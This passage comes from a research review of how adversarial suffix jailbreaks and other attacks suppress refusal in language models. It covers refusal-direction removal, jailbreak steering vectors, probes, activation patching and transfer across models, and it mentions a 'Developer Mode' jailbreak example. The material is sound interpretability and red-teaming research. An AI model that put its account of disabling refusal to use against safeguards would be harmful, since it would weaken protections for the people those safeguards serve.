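This formula assumes two independent sets of requests, but both suffixes were tested on the same set. With 100 requests, the everywhere suffix fails on 9 and the single-site suffix on 16. If the 9 are all among the 16, the results differ on seven requests, and the everywhere suffix succeeds on all seven. A split this one-sided would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. If the failures don't overlap at all, the results differ on 25 requests, split 16 to 9 in favour of the everywhere suffix, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. A proper test therefore needs the result for each request.

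A more serious problem is that each target is represented by one suffix. Testing that suffix on more requests gives a better estimate of how well it works, but not of how well the target works, because another search for the same target would produce a different suffix. Tan and colleagues repeated their attacks with ten random seeds and found a standard deviation of 5.1 points for phrase scores in Llama 3.2 1B. If scores from single searches in Llama 2 varied as much, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of √2 × 5.1, or 7.2 points, about the size of the gap. The real variation could be much larger, since Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes differed widely in universality.

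The result of this comparison reversed between versions of the study. In the 2025 course paper, the single-site suffix had the higher phrase score, 0.82 to 0.75. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, a version for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, also reports that the single site worked better and concludes that safety is "causally localized rather than redundantly distributed". The version published in June 2026 has an almost identical abstract, except that the finding and the conclusion are reversed.

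The everywhere suffix's phrase score rose by 16 points between the course paper and the published results, more than twice the gap that the final conclusion is based on. Changes in the setup may explain the rise. For example, the course paper used a separate refusal direction for each layer when it suppressed the direction everywhere. HarmBench is the only one of the three scores that gave the same order both times, with the single-site suffix ahead by 0.06 to 0.00 in the course paper and 0.04 to 0.01 in the published results.

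### A wider target may be easier to optimize

Another explanation Cakar and colleagues offer for their result is that a wider target may give the search a more informative gradient for choosing which tokens to swap.

This could happen because the gradient of the squared projection is proportional to the projection itself, so it shrinks as the projection approaches zero. Once a suffix has reduced the projection at the single site from 6 to 0.1, the search has almost nothing left to improve, even if the model still refuses. With a wider target, the remaining projections at other sites continue to guide the search.

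The everywhere target could also perform better even if refusal depended on just one site. If that site receives its signal from several earlier layers, a loss that includes those layers rewards partial progress in each of them, which may lead the search to a better suffix. Conversely, the everywhere target might perform worse even if refusal were distributed, because much of the optimization would go toward sites unrelated to refusal.

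To tell these cases apart, we need to know how far each search reduced its target projection. If a suffix lowers the single-site projection from 6 to 0.2 and the model still refuses, refusal probably doesn't depend on a high projection at that site. If the suffix only lowers it to 5, the search has failed, and the continued refusal is little evidence about where refusal is located. The success rates combine both kinds of failure. Selecting the suffix with the lowest loss doesn't help, because losses averaged over different sites aren't comparable.

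Kehe and colleagues attribute the low success rates in the course paper to searches that stopped before converging. If they are right, the differences between targets may reflect how quickly each search progressed.

### Larger models that resist the attack

The same difficulty affects what Cakar and colleagues infer about larger models. They attacked Google's Gemma 3 models with another search and scored the replies by checking for refusal phrases. The success rate fell from 0.58 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.34 at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. They suggest that larger models may encode safety in more dimensions or in a more distributed way.

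The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored a perfect 1.00, but only because the suffix made it incoherent. The drop in score between the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter models is harder to dismiss, though it has other possible causes. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, roughly twice that of Llama 3, which makes it harder to search for a suffix. Cakar and colleagues could not separate this effect from those of safety training. All the Gemma 3 models share this vocabulary, so its size alone can't explain why the larger ones resist better, but it may compound other difficulties that grow with the model.

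Larger models may also have had more effective safety training, or they may need a longer search. Tan and colleagues also saw success rates fall with size, to 4.0% in GPT-OSS-20B by the GPT-4o grader. They attributed the drop to a loss that is harder to minimize in larger models. Their three models come from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them either.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) suggests that the explanation may not lie in refusal. It measured how much more often attacks on Pythia models of different sizes succeeded when given more compute. Extra compute generally helped less against larger models, including on tasks that don't involve refusal, such as judging film reviews and detecting spam. On two other tasks, matching passwords and comparing word lengths, model size made little difference.

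A failed search is also only weak evidence that no effective suffix exists. Yeo and colleagues' search failed on Gemma 2 2B, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found suffixes that work on it. Without that second result, the failed search might have suggested that refusal in the model was too distributed for a suffix to defeat.

Experiments that remove directions from the network don't need the suffix search. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a LessWrong post, reports that removing more refusal directions made Qwen3 models comply more often, and that larger models required removing more of them. This supports the suggestion that refusal uses more dimensions in larger models, at least in that family. It doesn't show that refusal is spread over more layers or token positions, which the comparison of suffix targets was meant to test.

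### An experiment that could support the inference

A convincing comparison would need several independent searches for each target. If suffixes for the same target vary by about 5 points, five searches per target would make a 7-point gap slightly more than two standard errors. If they vary by 15 points, that would take about 37 searches per target.

Researchers would also have to match the difficulty of the searches. They could do this by recording the projection at every site and comparing suffixes that have reduced their targets by the same proportion. They could then test whether the model still refuses when the single site is fully suppressed but other sites are not. Graders should check the replies for both refusal and harmful content, and people should check a sample of the grades. Enough attacks must succeed to keep the success rates away from zero.

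The most useful addition would be an intervention that needs no search. Researchers could remove the refusal direction while the model processes plain harmful requests, first at the single site, then across one layer, at one token position and everywhere. Cakar and colleagues' table includes only removal throughout the network, which produced harmful answers to 62% of requests as scored by HarmBench. If removal at the single site came close to that figure, refusal would depend heavily on that site. If it had little effect, either other sites can support refusal or later layers rebuild the signal.

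Researchers could then restore the direction at that site while a successful suffix is present. If refusal returned, the signal at that site would be enough to overcome the attack, even if refusal can ordinarily arise in other ways. If refusal returned only after they restored the direction at many sites, that would be much better evidence that refusal is distributed across layers or positions than a seven-point difference between two suffixes.

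## Testing whether other attacks and models behave the same way

Most of what researchers know about how suffixes work inside a model comes from one search method and a few small models. These suffixes look like gibberish, while other jailbreaks give the model a persona or hide the request in a poem or a cipher. If all these attacks defeat refusal in the same way, findings about suffixes help explain refusal in general; otherwise, they may apply only to suffixes.

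### Stopping one attack with a vector from another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery looked for a common mechanism across 26 types of jailbreak, including optimized suffixes. They used 352 harmful requests and seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they ran the same requests with and without the jailbreak, recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the end of the instruction, and calculated

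jailbreak vector = mean(with jailbreak) − mean(without jailbreak).

They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one of these vectors at every token. In Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 14B, subtracting the vector from request-specific suffixes stopped every jailbreak tested, including those in plain English. Subtracting vectors from other types left at most 14% of the jailbreaks working on average. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 66% working.

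The vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. Two control vectors were much less similar to the rest. One was for happiness, and the other was for translating the request into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak.

This may be less surprising than it looks because, as with Yu and colleagues' evidence for a shared mechanism, the comparison is between prompts that a model mostly refuses and prompts that it often answers. Subtracting a jailbreak vector therefore pushes the model towards refusal, whatever the attack did earlier. The intervention also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points.

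To find out what the vectors have in common, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery removed each vector's component along their harmfulness direction and repeated the test. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak vectors | 2.3% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness part | 48.0% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 58.3% |
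| Random vector | 66.2% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.3% |

Without the harmfulness part, the vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over a random vector in Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B, and about half of it in Qwen. In MPT 7B they lost only 3%, so the jailbreaks there must share something else. The Llama 2 figures come from only 37 jailbreaks of two types. The harmfulness direction may also overlap with refusal.

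### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue that no single mechanism explains all jailbreaks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and tested them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict an attempt's success from the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can also detect non-linear patterns.

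The probes worked well on attack methods they had seen in training, with accuracy over 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Guessing would give 50%. The team then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% in four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe. It stayed between 74% and 79% in the fifth, Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

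Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. But a probe can also have low accuracy on an omitted method because its threshold is in the wrong place. The team balanced successes and failures in its main training data, but the test sets for the omitted methods seem to include every attempt. Suppose a method succeeds on 60% of requests and the probe labels every attempt a failure. The probe's accuracy is 40%, even if it scores the successful attempts higher than the failed ones and so has learned something that carries over to the new method. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes can't detect.

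Another of their experiments suggests that the attacks do have something in common. They used the probes to adjust a model's middle-layer activations while it processed 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing the activations towards what a non-linear probe associated with failed jailbreaks reduced average compliance from 21.0% to 4.8%. Pushing them the other way nearly doubled it. None of these requests contained a jailbreak, so the probe must have learned something that also affects ordinary refusal.

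### A shared late effect with different early causes

The two sets of results are compatible if different attacks start differently but end by weakening the same refusal signal. Suppose three numbers describe a model's state at the end of a prompt: the strength of its refusal signal, its response to a persona and its response to a suffix. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the strength of its refusal signal is above 1.5.

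| Prompt | State | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (5, 0, 0) | Refuses |
| Request with a persona that works | (1, 3, 0) | Complies |
| Request with a persona that fails | (2, 0, 0) | Refuses |
| Request with a suffix that works | (1, 0, 3) | Complies |
| Request with a suffix that fails | (2, 0, 0) | Refuses |

The successful persona changes the plain request's state by (−4, 3, 0), and the successful suffix changes it by (−4, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 16/25, or 0.64. Subtracting the persona vector from the state with the successful suffix gives (5, −3, 3). This restores the refusal signal to 5, so the model refuses, even though the suffix's effect on the third number remains.

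Now suppose we train a probe only on personas. Successful and failed personas differ by (−1, 3, 0), so the probe calculates

score = 3 × persona response − refusal signal.

The successful persona scores 8 and the failed one −2, so the probe's threshold is halfway between them, at 3. The successful suffix scores −1, so the probe wrongly predicts that it will fail. Yet the persona vector stops the suffix from working.

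A steering vector works on a new attack if it moves the shared signal far enough, but a probe relies on whatever best separates successful attacks from failed ones in its training data, and that may be specific to those attacks. Chua and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks differ in which signals they suppress also fits this explanation.

Some convergence is inevitable, because every successful attack has to make the model start or continue its reply differently. How much we can learn from suffixes depends on how early the attacks converge. If they converge in the first few layers, we can use suffixes to study most of the process that leads to refusal, but if they converge only near the output, we may learn little about how other jailbreaks reach that point.

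### Explaining individual jailbreaks

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) offers some evidence about where this happens. Kumar and Ahuja selected cases from Kirch and colleagues' collection in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version. For each case, they looked for the fewest internal changes that would restore refusal.

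Their method, LOCA, is a form of activation patching. Each change affects one token and one direction from a sparse autoencoder. LOCA replaces the activation's component along that direction with its value from the plain request. At each step, it estimates which change would bring the probabilities for the first reply token closest to those for the plain request, and makes that change. It then recalculates the estimates before choosing the next one.

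In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored the first token of the refusal after six to eight changes on average, even when it intervened in early layers. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, often still failed to restore it after 20 changes. LOCA does better partly because it recalculates after every change, so it can account for how the changes interact.

In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's prompt, but by the middle layers it had shifted towards template tokens. The results for Gemma 2 2B were similar. We would expect this if jailbreaks first affect different parts of the prompt and their effects then converge on the template tokens. The architecture explains some of the shift, because changes made in later layers have fewer layers left to carry them from the prompt to the reply. But this analysis of Llama stopped at layer 15 of 32, which leaves half the network to carry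 information forward.

In one example, a jailbreak told Llama that it was in "Developer Mode" and asked how to get illegal firearms. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature at a template token that usually responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature at a punctuation mark that usually responds to requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. Restoring refusal in layer 3 took five changes, and the explanation was harder to understand. The last change restored refusal even though it strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions.

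A set of changes that restores refusal doesn't necessarily reverse what the jailbreak did. LOCA has the same weakness as the suffix search, since both target a particular start to the reply, regardless of which internal changes produce it. For example, strengthening a sign of harm could restore refusal even if the attack never suppressed that sign.

Another of their tests makes the explanations look less specific. LOCA matches each token in the jailbreak with one in the plain request, but matching the user's tokens at random worked about as well as matching them by order or similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety information, so it hardly matters which one LOCA copies from.

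The first token can also be misleading. In 10% of the eligible Llama cases, the replies to the plain and jailbroken prompts began with the same word. One jailbreak made the model begin with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then answer anyway. LOCA still did better than the earlier methods when complete replies for 50 Llama cases were graded for harmful content.

### Rerouted computation in Llama 2

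Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to follow the path of a jailbreak through the network. An attribution graph is a map of one run of a model. Its nodes are internal features, and its edges estimate how strongly each feature influences later ones. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the team measured how much an attack changed it:

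rerouting = |strength under attack − original strength| ÷ original strength.

For example, a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If an attack reduces the second edge to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05, and the rerouting is 0.75. The team averaged the rerouting over the 20 strongest paths.

The paper compared 30 pairs of prompts in Llama 2 7B, each with a harmless prompt and a handwritten attack. Rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with attack success, while three other measures of change in the graph had no significant correlation. The paper concludes that successful jailbreaks redirect the model's computation around its safety features rather than simply switching those features off.

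Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the correlation depends on very few cases. All four moved gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one, for instance from cooking through chemistry to explosives. Among the 11 prompts of this kind, every success had more rerouting than every failure, which would happen by chance once in 330 times. But the researchers defined the group after seeing the results and added one of the successes because it resembled the others.

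Comparing each attack with a harmless prompt makes the results harder to interpret. A question about cooking and a question about explosives activate different features even without a jailbreak, so the rerouting could come from the change of topic. The measure of "safety suppression" counted features that were active on the harmless prompt and weaker under attack. Refusal features are unlikely to be very active on a harmless prompt, so the lack of a correlation is poor evidence that jailbreaks leave them intact. Comparing each attack with a plain harmful request would avoid both problems.

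Wagle and colleagues also tried to reverse the four successful attacks by removing the three strongest features that had appeared under each one, but this never restored refusal. They take this as a sign that attacks spread their effects over many features, though they acknowledge that the most active features may not be the ones that matter. Four cases are too few to rule out a useful intervention, since one that worked half the time would still fail in all four about 6% of the time.

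The team tested 500 more pairs, but the results were inconclusive because the two prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics. Their graphs had no paths in common, so the rerouting score was always zero. The graphs also cover only early layers. The study offers a hypothesis about one kind of handwritten jailbreak in one model, but little evidence about optimized suffixes.

### Transfer between requests

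There is stronger evidence that suffixes act on something common to many requests. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) optimized each suffix on a single request and found that some, though under 10%, were universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found their universal suffixes for Gemma 2 2B by searching on single requests.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested in four models whether a suffix optimized for one request transfers better to requests with similar meanings, such as from one request about fraud to another. Similarity predicted transfer only weakly, which suggests that suffixes don't mainly exploit a request's topic. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others.

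How strongly a request triggered refusal before a suffix was added was often a better predictor of whether the suffix would work. In three of the four models, suffixes were less likely to work on requests with a higher projection onto the refusal direction. When the researchers reworded requests for the two smaller models, suffixes also tended to work less well on versions with a higher projection. But the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18, so changes in the projection explained at most about 3% of the variation in suffix success. Rewording can also change how specific or harmful a request is, which could affect both the projection and suffix success.

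The results are consistent with a suffix lowering a refusal signal that many kinds of request share, and having to lower it more when a request starts with a stronger signal. They don't show how the model produces that signal, and it could do so differently for fraud than for violence.

### Transfer between models

Some suffixes also work on models they weren't optimized for. One possible explanation is that the models have similar safety mechanisms. Another is that they represent text in similar ways, so the same input disrupts them even if they organize refusal differently.

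Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, examined 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests and graded ten replies to each. To compare two models' representations, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, they found the 100 prompts whose activations were closest to those of a given prompt, and then calculated

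similarity = neighbours in both models ÷ neighbours in either model.

If each model has 100 neighbours and they share 50, there are 150 distinct neighbours in total and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure largely separate from refusal.

When two models had similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred strongly between some models with dissimilar representations, so similarity isn't necessary for strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But models with similar representations may also have similar training data or the same developer, and either could explain why they share weaknesses.

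To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. They also trained the imitating model on its own refusals so that it would keep declining harmful requests. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating Qwen model then had more success on Gemma. The same happened in two other pairs of models, and with suffixes optimized against the imitating model.

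This is good evidence that transfer doesn't require models to learn the same refusals. The imitating model wasn't trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests, so it couldn't have copied them. But it may have learned how the other model usually begins a helpful reply, which is what a suffix search is designed to produce. The training could therefore have increased transfer by making the models' replies more similar in wording, as well as by making their representations of prompts more similar.

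The 2026 version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. This fits the same explanation, since models learn similar things about ordinary language but may each handle ciphers differently.

An attack's failure to transfer doesn't prove that two models refuse through different mechanisms. Suppose models A and B each refuse when a certain number is high, but A stores that number in the first coordinate of its activations and B stores it in the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero stops A from refusing but has no effect on B, although both follow the same rule. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a version of this for two networks that give identical outputs through different representations. It also reports attacks on language models' internal representations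 that jailbreak the target model but fail on others.

A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this to explain why image jailbreaks often fail to transfer between vision-language models. Each model converts images into its own internal format, whereas text reaches different models in a common form. The contrast is less clear for suffixes because model families split text into tokens differently, so the same gibberish string may become different token sequences in Llama and Gemma.

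Transfer can also work better one way than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked on Qwen 2.5 3B more often than the reverse. When suffixes went from Llama to Qwen, largely the same factors predicted success as for Qwen's own suffixes, including the push away from the refusal direction. When suffixes went from Qwen to Llama, no factor reliably predicted success, probably because so few suffixes worked.

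Transfer is better evidence that models share representations than that they share a safety mechanism. The same suffix could remove the refusal signal in two models even if one produces that signal with a single attention head and the other with hundreds of neurons. To find out whether the mechanism is shared, researchers would have to trace the suffix's effect inside both models and compare the components involved.

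### The models behind the evidence

Most of the detailed evidence about suffixes comes from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A few measurements also cover models with 13 or 14 billion, such as Vicuna 13B and Qwen1.5 14B.

Studies of larger models usually don't examine how adversarial inputs work inside them. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models with up to 72 billion parameters but analysed their adversarial suffix only in the smallest model. Angell and colleagues included models with 70 billion parameters, but their results show which attacks transfer, not how they work.

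Kumar and Ahuja found that LOCA restored refusal of jailbreaks in Gemma 3 27B with about nine internal changes on average, but only from layer 36 onwards. In Llama 3.1 8B, it needed fewer changes and could make them in early layers. Refusal may be harder to restore from the early layers of larger models, but these two models also come from different families and have different sparse autoencoders. Llama's autoencoder was trained partly on chats, which may make it better at picking out features relevant to jailbreaks.

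The leading commercial models are even harder to study because outside researchers can check whether a suffix works but usually can't see the activations that would show why.

Reasoning models may write hundreds of tokens of intermediate steps between the template tokens and the answer, and each of these tokens can attend to the original request. This could give the model more chances to detect the harm and refuse. It could also make a successful attack more persistent, because if the early reasoning treats the request as acceptable, the later reasoning may build on that. To find out which happens, researchers would need to repeat the knockout and patching experiments on the reasoning tokens as well as the template tokens.
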